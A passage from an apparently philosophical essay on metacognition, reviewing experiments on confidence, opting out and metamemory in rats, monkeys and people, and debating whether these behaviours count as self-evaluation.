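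An experiment with rats gives this reading some support. In *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low*, smell and sound trials were randomly mixed, and a difficult choice in one sense influenced the rats' next choice in the other. The paper attributes this mainly to changes in the values of the actions, which do not depend on the sense used.

Varying the size of the reward can separate confidence from expected reward. An 80% chance of two drops of water gives higher confidence than a 50% chance of four drops, but a lower expected reward (1.6 drops rather than 2). *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* reports recordings from rats in a task that combined perceptual decisions with decisions about value. Orbitofrontal neurons fell into distinct groups, each matching one variable in a model of the rats' choices, and one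 of these variables was confidence.

O'Neill and Schultz (2018), in *Predictive coding of the statistical parameters of uncertain rewards by orbitofrontal neurons*, also found that mostly separate groups of neurons code expected value, risk and probability. These findings make it more plausible that some orbitofrontal neurons track confidence itself. But a probability need not be about oneself either. A lottery ticket's chance of winning is also a number between 0 and 1, and someone can estimate it without judging her own abilities.

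A shared scale can measure something about the chooser other than accuracy. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* argues that people's confidence reports often do not resemble an estimate of the probability of being correct, and proposes that people instead estimate how likely they would be to make the same decision again. People can also make this estimate for choices with no correct answer, such as which of two snacks to buy. The estimate is self-directed, but it can be high when the decision is wrong, as when someone with a misleading map is sure they would take the same wrong turning every time.

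### A scale put together from separate signals

A shared scale could also arise only at the last step. An animal could build two lookup tables from experience, one giving its success rate for displays at each distance from the density boundary and the other doing the same for tones. Since both contain success rates, the animal could compare a display with a tone and use one cut-off for both. But it would have no table for a third task.

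The experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues is probably the most direct test of a common scale in people. Participants made two judgements in a row and then said which one they were more confident about. In some pairs, both judgements were about the tilt of striped patches or both were about the pitch of tones. Other pairs had one of each. De Gardelle and colleagues reasoned that if confidence came in a format specific to each task, people would compare two judgements less precisely when the tasks differed.

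De Gardelle and colleagues measured how much people's sensitivity on the judgements they preferred exceeded their average sensitivity. For visual judgements, the gain was 62% when people compared them with other visual judgements and 71% when they compared them with auditory ones. For auditory judgements, it was 39% within the task and 30% across tasks. Averaged over both tasks, the data from the 20 people were about four times as likely if comparing across tasks did not reduce the gain as if it did.

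People could be this precise even if each task produced a separate signal that they then converted to a common scale. De Gardelle and colleagues describe their result as a conversion to an abstract format "without additional error". The experimenters also kept accuracy at about 80% in both tasks, so people could have done well just by judging whether each trial was easy or hard compared with others of the same task.

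The test would be stricter if accuracy differed between the tasks. *Confidence is higher in touch than in vision* points out that someone who is right half the time by touch and three quarters of the time by sight should be less confident when relying on touch. Ranking each trial only against trials using the same sense would miss this difference. The paper's main finding, that people are more confident in touch than in vision when the stimulus is ambiguous, suggests that the senses may not always share one mapping from accuracy to confidence.

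West, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Modality independent or modality specific?*, compared models of how people arrive at their confidence in visual and auditory judgments. Eight people sorted striped patches by tilt and tones by pitch, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The experimenters varied the contrast of the patches and the loudness of the tones to change how noisy the evidence was. The best-fitting models based confidence on the distance between the percept and the category boundary, with an adjustment for noise.

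Such an adjustment can create a shared scale without using probabilities. Dividing a distance by noise in the same units, whether hertz or degrees, leaves a number with no units. This number often rises and falls with the probability of being correct, but not always. In one version of the task, a narrow category lay inside a wide one. A stimulus at the centre of the narrow category had only an 80% chance of belonging to it, whereas one equally far from the boundary on the outer side had about a 98% chance of belonging to the wide category. Models based on probability fitted people's ratings relatively poorly, particularly in this version.

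West and colleagues also found that their model worked best when they estimated all its settings separately for vision and hearing. People seem to use the same kind of calculation in both senses but tune it differently in each. This is compatible with a common scale but suggests the scale depends on separate knowledge about each sense.

A signal can be self-evaluation even if its values for different tasks have separate origins. A student who checks her past marks in each subject before predicting which exam will go best is surely evaluating herself. The animal's two tables likewise contain its own success rates, although one could also read them as records of how often each answer to each stimulus is rewarded. But the tables cannot provide confidence for a task that the animal has never practised. For that, the animal needs a way to place new evidence on the shared scale before feedback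 has shown how often such evidence leads it to the right answer.

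## Requiring that confidence guide many kinds of decision

The third argument for transfer holds that a confidence signal is self-evaluation only if it has *generality of use*, meaning that the same signal can guide many different decisions. People use their confidence this way. Someone who is unsure when her train leaves might check the timetable, set off early or warn a friend that she may be late. A monkey, by contrast, could rate displays, tones and memories on one scale and still use the ratings for a single purpose, such as deciding when to press a decline key.

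*Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness* (Shea and Heyes, 2009) contains a detailed proposal for testing this, though the paper is about which type of metamemory would be good evidence that an animal is conscious. *Metamemory* is the ability to keep track of whether one remembers something accurately.

### A choice made before the test appears

Shea and Heyes build on Hampton's 2001 study, in which rhesus monkeys could decline a memory test before it appeared. On each trial, the monkey saw one of four pictures, then a blank screen for 12.5 to 200 seconds. He then touched either a test flag, which brought up all four pictures and a chance to earn a peanut, or an escape flag, which earned him an ordinary food pellet. On about a third of the trials, he had only the test flag.

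Because he chose before the four pictures came back, he could not base his choice on whether one of them looked right. The set of pictures also changed every day, so he had little chance to learn which ones he tended to forget.

The monkey escaped more often after longer delays. He may have been choosing based on his fading memory, or he may simply have learned that tests go badly after a long wait. His accuracy counts against the simpler rule. It fell with longer delays on forced tests, presumably because he was forgetting the picture, but stayed high even after long delays on the tests he chose to take.

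Some made-up numbers show why the length of the delay cannot explain this by itself. Suppose that after 200 seconds the monkey still remembers the picture on 40 trials out of 100 and guesses among the four pictures on the rest. On forced tests he gets 40 right from memory and about 15 by luck, or 55%. Now suppose he can escape, and does so on half of these trials. If he decides only by the delay, he cannot tell remembered trials from forgotten ones, because the delay is always 200 seconds, so he takes a random half of the tests and still scores 55%. If he decides by his memory, he takes the 40 tests on which he remembers the picture and 10 others, and scores 85%.

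The delay may still have influenced him. The comparison shows only that he was also responding to something that varied between trials with the same delay, and Shea and Heyes find it plausible that this was the strength of his memory. Smith and colleagues also cite the study's finding that monkeys declined far more often on blank trials, where no picture appeared at the start, than on ordinary trials with the same delay. An outsider who had watched the screen could have predicted this, but an animal must still retain something through the delay to act on the absence of a picture.

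Shea and Heyes trust this design more than some similar ones. In Foote and Crystal's experiment, the hole that rats used to decline was still present but unlit on forced trials, so some rats may have scored worse because they poked their noses into it by mistake. The rats also gave each answer in a fixed place and could have decided based on the position their bodies were already in. Shea and Heyes would still like to see Hampton's result replicated, which they attribute to a single monkey.

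### Why a memory flag is not enough

Hampton proposed that an internal "flag" might mark whether the monkey remembered the picture. Shea and Heyes argue that such a flag would already be a metarepresentation. They use an undemanding condition, on which an internal state R represents a state of affairs P if the animal acquires R through learning, R varies with P and leads to behaviour, and the behaviour makes sense given P. The flag meets this condition, and it can also be wrong. The monkey makes a mistake if he takes the test without remembering the picture, or if he escapes when he does remember it. So they think the flag's content is something like "I have a memory of a visual stimulus".

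They call this kind of metarepresentation *low-level* because it requires no concepts or reasoning. Even a computer that keeps track of its own memory registers has it, and such a computer is very unlikely to be conscious. A state's level depends on how sophisticated it is, whether it is about the system itself or the outside world. A person's belief that there was a red rose on the table, for example, is a high-level state about the world.

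To find what else is needed, Shea and Heyes look for tasks that people seem to perform only with awareness, and then look for the mechanism behind those tasks in animals. One example is learning to blink at a tone that signals a puff of air to the eye. People can learn this without noticing the connection if the puff arrives while the tone is still sounding, but if it arrives shortly after the tone has stopped, learning seems to go together with awareness of the connection. If this holds up, researchers could describe the mechanism behind the second kind of learning and check which animals have it.

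For memory, they choose availability as the criterion. They also consider requiring thoughts with the structure of sentences, but nobody knows how to test for those in an animal without language. When someone consciously recalls a picture and judges that she could recognise it, she can apparently use that judgement in whatever she does next. Their *condition C* therefore requires that the animal represents that it has a memory of something it perceived, that it can form this representation in a variety of situations, and that it can use it to control a range of different actions.

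They leave the word "can" deliberately vague. Roughly, when the animal's preferences or the available rewards change, it should be able to use the representation in a new way without relearning how to keep track of its memory.

Information that reliably guides one action is not always available to guide another. Shea and Heyes describe experiments by Cowey and Stoerig on monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side. When the monkeys had to touch a target in the affected half of their visual field, they were right almost every time. In a later task, they could also touch a box that they had learned to use when there was no target. They touched the box on 92–98% of the trials with a target in the affected half. Shea and Heyes do not treat this as evidence that healthy monkeys are conscious, because interpreting the results already assumes that they are.

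### The tests that Shea and Heyes propose

Hampton's monkey may have learned to track his memory only under the conditions of his training, where the length of the delay determined how much he forgot. Shea and Heyes therefore suggest weakening the memory in another way, by keeping the delay short and showing some pictures very briefly and others for longer. A monkey that goes by the strength of his memory should escape more often after the brief ones. On these trials his reward would not depend on his answer, so he could not learn during the experiment that brief pictures lead to failure.

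But the monkey might have learned earlier that things seen briefly are hard to recognise, because this is also true outside the laboratory. Shea and Heyes accept this objection. Adding distractions before or after the picture would make earlier learning a less likely explanation. To rule it out, they would interfere with the memory directly, chemically or electrically, and compare the results with those of sham treatments. A monkey has no everyday experience of how such interference affects tests.

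They also propose changing what the monkey has to do. He might pull one of two levers instead of touching a flag, or the memory test might reward him for choosing the picture he had *not* seen. Once he has had time to learn what the levers do or how the new test works, he should again escape more often after long delays, and his advantage on chosen tests should again be largest after those delays.

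These changes are a less strict test of generality of use than one might want. While the monkey learns the new arrangement, he also builds up a new history of rewards, so the kind of associative explanation that Crystal and Foote offer could still explain his behavior. The decision also stays the same. The levers require a new movement, and the reversed memory test requires him to use his memory of the picture differently, but his confidence still affects only whether he takes the test. A harder version would let him decide whether to look at the picture again, or how much food to stake on his answer.

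### Evidence of consciousness and evidence of self-evaluation

Shea and Heyes claim that if an animal met condition C, we would have good evidence that it was conscious. This claim depends on people meeting the condition only when they report remembering consciously. Shea and Heyes arrived at this idea by reflecting on their own experience, which they admit is weak support, and they leave it to be tested by experiments on people.

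Shea and Heyes's view does not support using transfer as a criterion for self-evaluation. They count the monkey's flag as a representation of his own memory *before* he has passed any transfer test. On their view, a flag with only one use would be poor evidence of consciousness, but it would still be about the monkey's memory. So anyone who thinks self-evaluation requires a signal to be used across tasks must either disagree with them about the flag or hold that self-evaluation takes more than representing one's own memory.

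The argument might go like one about thermostats. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and switches off the heating. We can explain this without saying that the strip measures anything. If the same strip also opened a window, moved a needle on a dial and set off an alarm, the natural explanation would be that the device measures temperature. Similarly, a weak memory might be directly linked to touching the escape flag. But if the same state also led the monkey to look again and to stake less food, the simplest explanation would be that he registers how well he remembers.

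I find this persuasive as a point about evidence, but it does not show that a single use is too few.

 The strip bends with the temperature whatever else it is connected to.

Another objection is that a monkey could pass every test without understanding its memory *as* a memory, because the memory state might simply drive its choices. Shea and Heyes reply that if consciousness of a memory required such understanding, researchers would need more demanding tests, like those for whether animals understand other minds. Someone who thinks metacognition requires a concept of knowledge or belief could give the same reply. The objection has less force on the procedural view, which requires only feelings of confidence or uncertainty.

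At the end of their paper, Shea and Heyes wonder whether consciousness requires a representation of the memory at all. They suggest that a memory available for many actions might be good enough evidence of consciousness without one. It would not be good enough evidence of self-evaluation. A monkey that remembers a red square can pick it out, avoid it or search for another like it, but in all these uses the memory represents the square and not the monkey's own memory.

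### Declining under a memory load

Psychologists distinguish automatic processes, in which a stimulus triggers a practised response with little attention, from controlled ones, which draw on attention and working memory, the limited store in which we actively hold information for a short time. Smith and colleagues argue that declining a trial must be controlled. A display near the boundary could be sparse or dense, so neither answer is reliably right and practice cannot attach a fixed response to it. A controlled process has to choose the response, for instance by setting a criterion or recalling what has worked before.

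If declining a trial draws on executive attention, a second demanding task should interfere with it. Smith, Coutinho and colleagues (2013), in *Executive-attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, tested this with four macaques that classified displays as sparse or dense. The monkeys also had a third response, which either declined difficult trials or identified displays of middling density. Sometimes they had to do a memory task at the same time, and this disrupted declining far more than it disrupted the sparse, dense or middle responses.

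The middle response is a useful comparison because it is also used for densities at the centre of the scale. If declining were just a learned reaction to middling densities, like Rule A, the memory task should have affected both responses about equally. But the two may have differed in their rewards, since a correct middle response presumably earned food, whereas declining in this kind of task often only moves the monkey on to the next trial. A monkey occupied with the memory task might neglect the less rewarding option first.

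In *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, Hampton (2019) takes the result to suggest that judging a display and judging one's own judgement are substantially distinct processes. Brain scans of people doing a similar task also show a difference. According to Smith and colleagues, "sparse" and "dense" responses were associated with activity in visual areas and parts of the striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, while declining was associated with activity in a broad network that included prefrontal and parietal cortex.

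Many tasks use working memory, so a signal that depends on it may be available to many decisions. This only indirectly supports the idea that the signal guides many kinds of decision, because the monkeys used it for one decision, and a process can need executive control without being about the mind. Smith and colleagues claim only that the result is consistent with the possibility that declining is an elementary sign of metacognition.

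### General sources and general uses

A confidence signal that draws on many tasks may still guide only one kind of decision, and the reverse is also possible. Two imaginary monkeys, Ada and Ben, show the difference. Ada's signal responds to her judgements of density and pitch and to her memory for pictures, but it affects only whether she touches the escape flag. When offered another look at a picture, she accepts no more often if she has forgotten it than if she remembers it. Ben's signal responds only to his memory for pictures, so it can't guide him when he judges a display. But when his memory signal is low, he will escape, look again or stake less food, depending on which option is available.

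Suppose both monkeys have trained on Hampton's task, with delays and an escape flag. Different transfer tests would then give different results:

| New test | Generality it measures | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly shown pictures, same flag | Source, within one task | Passes | Passes |
| Density judgements, same flag | Source, across tasks | Passes | Fails |
| Picture memory, with a chance to look again | Use | Fails | Passes |
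| Density judgements, with food to stake | Source and use | Fails | Fails |

Real experiments resemble both cases. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) adaptively monitor uncertainty while multi-tasking*, Smith, Redford and colleagues addressed the worry about stimulus-bound rules by giving macaques several tasks in the same sessions, with one response for declining trials. Four of the five monkeys used this response adaptively. The result is evidence about the sources of the monkeys' confidence, because that confidence had only one use, deciding whether to decline.

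In *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, Brown, Basile and colleagues used one kind of memory test but varied the decision that confidence could guide. In one experiment, eight monkeys could decline a test and receive one food pellet, or take it and earn two for a correct answer. In another, the same eight and three more could look at the sample again before answering. In both, the monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take immediately than on tests where they had no choice. This is consistent with a single confidence signal guiding both decisions, but the monkeys had already been trained in both procedures, so it does not show that they transferred the signal from one to the other.

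The two procedures may depend on more than one signal. The monkeys' advantage on chosen tests was larger when they could see the test pictures while deciding. Brown and colleagues infer that in that case the monkeys combined working memory with a sense of which picture looked most familiar.

Changing the rewards is a simpler way to test whether an animal uses a confidence signal. If a correct answer earns two pellets, a wrong one earns nothing and declining earns one, a monkey that wants as many pellets as possible should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If declining earns one and a half pellets, the cut-off rises to 75%. A signal that shows only whether a memory is present cannot distinguish a 60% chance from an 80% one, so the monkey could not use it to make this adjustment. In *Cashing out*, Zakrzewski, Perdue and colleagues note that experiments on animal metacognition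 usually keep risks and rewards fixed, which may encourage inflexible behaviour.

One could also test source and use together by leaving out one combination during training. Suppose a monkey learns to decline both memory tests and density judgements, and to stake food on its memories but never on its density judgements. If it had a separate rule for each combination, it would have to learn the missing one from scratch. With a shared signal, it could stake food sensibly on its density judgements at once. Separate learning becomes less plausible as the number of tasks and decisions grows, because ten tasks and ten decisions would need a hundred separate rules but only twenty links to and from a shared signal.

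The rat neurons that Masset and colleagues recorded come close to this arrangement. They signalled confidence in decisions based on two different senses, and the rats used that confidence in two kinds of later behaviour, but no combination of sense and behaviour was new to them. Researchers can more easily leave a combination out of training with language models, which can learn two forms of confidence report on different sets of questions.

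## The objection that a general signal need not be about the self

Suppose a monkey's confidence signal is general in both its inputs and its uses. It responds to displays, tones and memories, and the monkey uses it to decline trials, look again and stake food, even on new tasks. Some critics of animal metacognition would still deny that the monkey is evaluating itself. In their view, the signal might be about the current task or the likely result of answering.

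### Judging the task instead of oneself

The psychologist Josef Perner raised this problem in 2012, and the philosopher Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, calls it "Perner's Challenge". A monkey that declines hard trials may simply have judged that the trials are difficult. Tones can be difficult as well as displays, so the monkey could use the same judgement on a new task at once. The judgement need not be about the monkey, even though it depends on the monkey's eyesight and memory. Similarly, someone who says "This room is hot" is talking about the room, even though how hot it feels depends on the person's body.

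Suppose a person with a fever finds every room hot. Her judgement reflects the state of her body and carries over to each new room, but it is still a mistaken judgement about the room. She is judging herself only when she attributes the heat to her fever.

Langland-Hassan uses the comparison to question Hampton's requirement that an animal's choices not rest on cues in the environment. If difficulty is such a cue, existing experiments have not excluded all environmental cues. If it isn't, someone needs to explain how difficulty differs from the heat of a room.

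Perner and Dienes, in *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?*, give a broader reason why behaviour is weak evidence of thoughts about oneself. To predict whether a colleague will come to a meeting, you have to consider whether she knows about it, but you can predict whether you will go yourself just by knowing that there is a meeting, without also considering that you know.

Perner and Dienes apply this to an experiment in which chimpanzees and young children could peek into several tubes before choosing the one that held a reward. Both peeked more often when they had not seen where the reward went. Perner and Dienes argue that not knowing where it was could have made them look, even if they were unaware that they didn't know.

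The critics' reply works best for knowledge that an animal either has or lacks. But in most opt-out tasks, the monkey has some evidence for an answer and declines more often as that evidence gets weaker. To explain this, the critics need a first-order state that comes in degrees. Risk and judged difficulty are two candidates.

### Weighing the risk of answering

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended first-order explanations of these experiments since 2008. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he summarises a version he developed with J. B. Ritchie. A monkey looking at a display near the boundary imagines pressing the "dense" key. It knows how the experiment works, so it appraises this action as unlikely to succeed, which makes the action seem bad. The "sparse" key seems bad for the same reason. Declining seems better than either, so the monkey declines. Its uncertainty affects its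 choice, but it never has to represent itself as uncertain.

Carruthers and Williams accept that monkeys make flexible decisions under executive control, so evidence against simple conditioning does not count against their account. The account also allows for transfer, because an animal can appraise the risk of a choice it has never faced. Carruthers thinks it can also explain why a memory task disrupts declining, since the monkey has to rehearse its options in working memory.

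Some researchers call any process that monitors or controls other mental processes metacognitive. Carruthers and Williams object that a process can monitor or control another without being about it. Attention controls perception, but researchers don't usually call attention metacognitive. The brain also monitors sights and sounds that a person is not attending to, in case one of them matters. When someone notices her name across a noisy room, this monitoring has picked out the name without having to represent that she is hearing it.

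The objection does not require an animal to have the concept of uncertainty. Someone in a forest can think "That might be dangerous" about a shadowy shape without recognising it as a bear. An animal might similarly represent its own uncertainty without recognising it as uncertainty. But it would still have to represent that uncertainty, not just react to it.

The same dispute arises over memory. Shea and Heyes held that if a monkey takes a test only when it remembers the picture, it has an internal flag meaning roughly "I have a memory". Carruthers suggests instead that the monkey asks, in effect, what was on the screen, and takes the test if an image comes to mind, so the remembered picture guides the choice by itself. They disagree partly about whether the monkey has any state, separate from the memory, that registers the memory's presence.

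### Rule C

A third rule for the animal that judges density and pitch can express the risk account. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs 1 point and declining earns half a point. If the animal's chance of being right is p, the expected payoff for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Under Rule C, the animal declines whenever this payoff is below 0.5, which happens when p is below 0.75. This is the same cut-off as in Rule B, where the animal compares its chance of being right with a fixed standard.

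Rules B and C agree on every task as long as the payoffs stay the same. At a density of 46 or a tone of 2,020 Hz, the animal has a 0.66 chance of being right, so answering is worth about 0.3 points and it declines under either rule. At a density of 62 or a tone of 2,060 Hz, its chance is 0.88, so answering is worth nearly 0.8 points and it answers under either rule.

Changing the payoffs does not help much. If a correct answer earns a, an error costs b and declining earns s, answering pays better than declining when

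p > (s + b) / (a + b)

| Correct answer | Error | Declining | Answer when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| +1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

An animal using Rule B with a fixed cut-off of 0.75 would decline too often in the last two cases. But an animal that judges its own accuracy could learn to lower its cut-off when errors have milder consequences, and it would then behave just like an animal using Rule C.

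The objection bears on an argument about capuchin monkeys. *Metacognition is prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009) reports that capuchins easily learned a "middle" response for displays of medium density but almost never used a decline response in a matching task. Pigeons also failed to respond adaptively to uncertainty. Couchman and colleagues argue that these animals are good at first-order learning, so declining must require something more.

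Carruthers and Ritchie proposed that capuchins might just be less sensitive to risk. Carruthers and Williams describe a later experiment that made the task riskier by having capuchins choose among six items instead of two, which cut the chance of a lucky guess from 50% to below 20%. The capuchins then began to decline trials adaptively.

The bottom row of the table shows how this could happen. An animal that hardly minds errors should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.20. It would never decline a choice between two options, because even a guess has a 0.50 chance of being right, but it would decline a pure guess among six options, which has a 0.17 chance. The result weakens the argument from capuchins' failures, but it does not show that capuchins use Rule C, because a capuchin that evaluated itself would have had just as little reason to decline the original task.

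Couchman and colleagues also argue that Carruthers's own account includes metacognition. In 2008, he proposed a gatekeeping mechanism that, when two plans are almost equally strong, makes the animal hold back from the stronger one and look for more information. They reply that this mechanism is second-order because it assesses whether first-order cognition can produce a correct response.

The reply succeeds if metacognition is defined as monitoring and control, but it is less convincing if metacognition has to be about one's own mind. Carruthers described the mechanism as comparing the strengths of two plans, while Couchman and colleagues claimed that it assesses whether the plans are correct. Similarly, a buzzer that sounds when the two pans of a balance are nearly level responds to the weights in the pans and does not measure how well the balance works.

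### Whether estimating the chance of success is enough

Perhaps Rule C involves self-evaluation after all, because the animal needs an estimate of p. That estimate depends on how noisy the animal's perception is, which is a fact about the animal.

But a brain can take its own noise into account without evaluating itself. *The Meanings of Metacognition* (Nagel, 2014) describes an account of how people weight their senses by precision, as in the earlier example of the buoy, without a monitor that checks how well each sense is working. On this account, when vision gets noisier, a wider spread of neurons responds to the same object, and this scattered activity automatically has less influence on the combined estimate.

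An animal might arrive at p in the same way, with the noise already built into its evidence. It would then decline more often in poor light because its evidence from the display was weaker, without registering that its eyesight had become less reliable. Facts about the animal would affect its confidence, but that confidence would not be a self-evaluation.

Nagel thinks that genuine metacognition begins when information about one mental process "takes on a life of its own" as an input to another. An example is *fluency*, the feeling that some mental activity is easy. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Those asked for 12 rated themselves as *less* assertive, apparently because they had found it hard to think of so many. The effect disappeared when the experimenters told people that background music would make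 recall harder, which gave them another explanation for the difficulty.

Learned responses to fluency can also transfer. People normally judge trivia statements as more likely to be true when the text contrasts strongly with its background. Nagel describes another experiment in which brief training reversed this habit by making the high-contrast statements false. The reversal carried over to statements that were all in black on white, some of which felt easier to read because they had flashed on the screen earlier. People had evidently learned something about ease of reading, not just about colour.

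This is close to a human case of the problem Perner raised. The feeling came from people's own processing and had more than one source, but they used it to judge whether statements about the world were true. Nagel thinks that thoughts about one's own mind play a part. She suggests that when a statement feels unusually easy to process, a person interprets herself as remembering it. If so, the feeling supports self-evaluation only with the help of concepts such as memory, and transfer alone does not show that people used them.

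### Hesitation and other shared cues

An animal may be able to pass a transfer test without estimating p. Suppose it answers quickly on 80% of displays and gets 90% of those right, but hesitates on the other 20% and gets 60% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 84%. If it learns to decline whenever it has hesitated, its accuracy on the trials it still answers rises to 90%. Difficult tones will probably make it hesitate too, so it can use the same rule for them from the first trial.

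Anyone with a stopwatch could apply this rule to the animal just as well. If a public cue that happens to come from the animal's own body is enough for self-evaluation, then someone who learns from a video that she blinks before lying is doing the same kind of thing as the monkey. She learns something about herself, but in the way an observer would.

Psychologists disagree about how to treat cues such as hesitation or slowness. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, Proust (2019) says that a response must not be based on these cues if it is to count as animal metacognition. But she adds that in people the cue from a slow response originates in the brain and produces a private feeling, so she does not regard it as merely behavioural.

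Experimenters can check for a rule based on slowness by choosing tasks that differ in whether errors are slow. In Davidson and colleagues' study, for example, only the auditory errors were slow. An animal that learned to decline after quick responses in a visual task like theirs would decline the wrong trials when it moved on to tones.

Hampton's remedy is to offer the choice before the test appears, so that the monkey cannot use hesitation between the test's answers as a cue, though it could still notice how slowly the picture comes back to mind. This does not answer Carruthers's objection, because on his account the monkey can search its memory, find no picture and foresee that the test will go badly. Offering the choice first therefore helps to show that the animal uses a private cue, but not that it represents the cue as a fact about itself.

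### Comparing declining with reported confidence

People who take opt-out tests often say they declined because they felt uncertain, which might suggest that monkeys decline for the same reason. Carruthers and Williams reply that people habitually explain behaviour in terms of mental states, so they could correctly infer afterwards that they had been uncertain, even if they were not aware of it when they chose.

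Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, including Carruthers, looked for better evidence in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (2019). They reasoned that if declining depends on people's awareness of their own uncertainty, even a wordless awareness, that awareness should also affect how they report their confidence. People who are good at judging when to decline should then tend to be good at reporting their confidence.

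The participants were 21 autistic adults and 22 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. In the opt-out task, they saw two lines or two patches of dots and had to click the longer line or the patch with more dots. They won 10p for a right answer, lost 10p for a wrong one and could skip the trial by clicking an arrow. In the confidence task, they had to answer every trial and then say whether they were confident. Saying "yes" won 10p after a right answer and lost 10p after a wrong one, while saying "no" had no effect on their winnings. Each task had 60 scored trials, and people who judged lines in one task judged dots in the other.

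The researchers scored the opt-out task by how much harder the skipped trials were than the accepted ones. For the confidence task they used a measure called gamma:

G = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Here a and b are the numbers of confident answers that were right and wrong, and c and d are the numbers of unconfident answers that were right and wrong. For example, someone with 36 confident right answers, 10 confident errors, 6 unconfident right answers and 8 unconfident errors has a gamma of 0.66. A gamma of zero means that confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

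The correlation between the two scores was 0.12, not significantly different from zero. The autistic participants had lower gamma scores than the others, but the groups did not differ significantly in how sensibly they skipped trials. Participants also took two tests of *mindreading*, the ability to work out what other people think or feel. Scores on these tests accounted for 14% of the variation in gamma and less than 1% of the variation in the opt-out score.

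Carruthers had predicted in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* that declining and judging one's own uncertainty would dissociate in autistic people. A follow-up by Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, found a similar pattern in autistic children and adolescents. It also found that doing a mindreading task at the same time made non-autistic adults less accurate at judging their confidence but did not affect their opting out.

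The low correlation of 0.12 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because with 43 people it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.19 to 0.41. This range includes 0.38, the correlation between mindreading and gamma that the researchers took to be meaningful.

The payoffs also gave people little reason to skip a trial. They match the middle row of the table above, where answering has higher expected winnings than skipping whenever the chance of being right is above 0.50. In a choice between two options, someone who cared only about expected winnings would never need to skip. On average, the autistic participants skipped 6% of trials (about four each) and the others skipped 13% (about eight each). A score based on so few trials will be noisy, and noise tends to make a correlation harder to detect.

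The scores also measured different things. Gamma compares confidence with whether the answer was right, but the opt-out score compares skipping with the physical difficulty of the display. Someone who noticed her attention had lapsed and skipped those trials, easy or hard, would get no credit for it in the opt-out score.

Nicholson and colleagues argue that success in an opt-out task does not require metacognition. They do not claim that macaques lack metacognition, or even that macaques don't use it when they opt out. The contrast between the autistic and non-autistic groups is stronger evidence for their claim than the low correlation, particularly since the follow-up found the contrast again.

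### Proust's feelings and Langland-Hassan's repair

Proust can accept all of these findings, because she also expects that declining and reporting one's confidence will not always go together. She defends procedural metacognition, which requires feelings but no concept of a mind. On her account, unconscious processes pick up cues such as how quickly an answer comes to mind or how many rival answers the question brings up. These processes produce *noetic feelings*, such as a feeling of knowing or of uncertainty, which the animal uses to decide what to do.

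Proust describes an experiment in which children aged three and a half learned which objects went with which animals. When they rated their memory on a scale of smiling faces, their ratings did not distinguish correct answers from mistakes. But they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly. The children seem to have had a useful signal before they could report it reliably.

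Carruthers and Williams allow that procedural and reported metacognition might be separate abilities, but they see little reason to think so. They add that anyone who thinks they are separate must give up the idea that monkeys' opting out is a first step towards human self-awareness. This is a problem for researchers who hope to find the origins of human self-knowledge in monkeys, but a separate ability could still be a form of self-evaluation.

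Proust still has to explain what makes the procedural kind metacognitive. She denies that noetic feelings are metarepresentations and relies partly on a *double accumulator* model. As Langland-Hassan explains it, the first accumulator gathers evidence for two possible answers until one leads by a set amount. The second adjusts that amount based on past successes and failures. A monkey might start by answering "dense" whenever the evidence for it leads by five units. If too many of those answers are wrong, the second accumulator raises the required lead to eight.

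Langland-Hassan points out that although we naturally describe the second accumulator as evaluating the monkey's decisions, we could equally say it tracks how difficult a question can be before answering is no longer worthwhile. On that description, the whole process is about the task. He also doubts Proust's claim that noetic feelings represent properties of the underlying neural activity. A computational model like hers could in principle run on something other than neurons, so its later stages don't obviously need to represent neurons.

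Proust has a better case against the idea that animals track only reward. She cites an experiment by Zakrzewski and colleagues in which monkeys collected tokens for correctly classifying displays as sparse or dense. A monkey that made a mistake lost all the tokens it had collected. Before answering, it could cash them in, but it then had to wait and still classify the same display. The monkeys mostly cashed in when they were uncertain, so they were not just avoiding unpleasant displays.

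A simple calculation shows what the monkey had to combine. If it holds n tokens and the delay is as bad as losing t tokens, it should cash in when

(1 − p) × n > t

Suppose the delay is as bad as losing half a token. With one token at stake, the monkey should cash in only if its chance of error is above 50%, but with five tokens it should do so whenever that chance is above 10%. To do this well, it needs an estimate of its chance of error that is separate from how much it stands to lose.

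However, Rule C also requires such an estimate, so the experiment does not favour Proust over Carruthers. Carruthers and Ritchie had asked whether an uncertain animal feels bad about the likelihood of making an error or about the likelihood of missing a reward. When every error loses the monkey tokens, it would behave the same way in either case.

Langland-Hassan proposes a different way to connect opting out with self-knowledge. To find out whether you believe that it is raining, you usually look at the weather, not into your own mind. If you find that it is raining, you can safely conclude that you believe it. Philosophers call this an *ascent routine*. It doesn't explain how you know that you have no opinion on whether it is raining in San Francisco, because you can't learn that from any fact about the weather.

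He suggests that judged difficulty can fill the gap. Someone could follow the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer", as long as she judges the difficulty by trying to answer the question herself. Registering difficulty, unlike registering the heat of a room, would then give a monkey one component of an ability that lets creatures with the concept of uncertainty know their own ignorance.

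For the rule to work, difficulty has to depend on whether you can find an answer you can rely on, not on how much effort the question takes. You can tell without effort that you have no idea what a stranger ate for breakfast, and you can be confident of getting a long multiplication right even if it is hard work. Judging difficulty in this sense is much closer to making a judgement about yourself than judging the heat of a room is.

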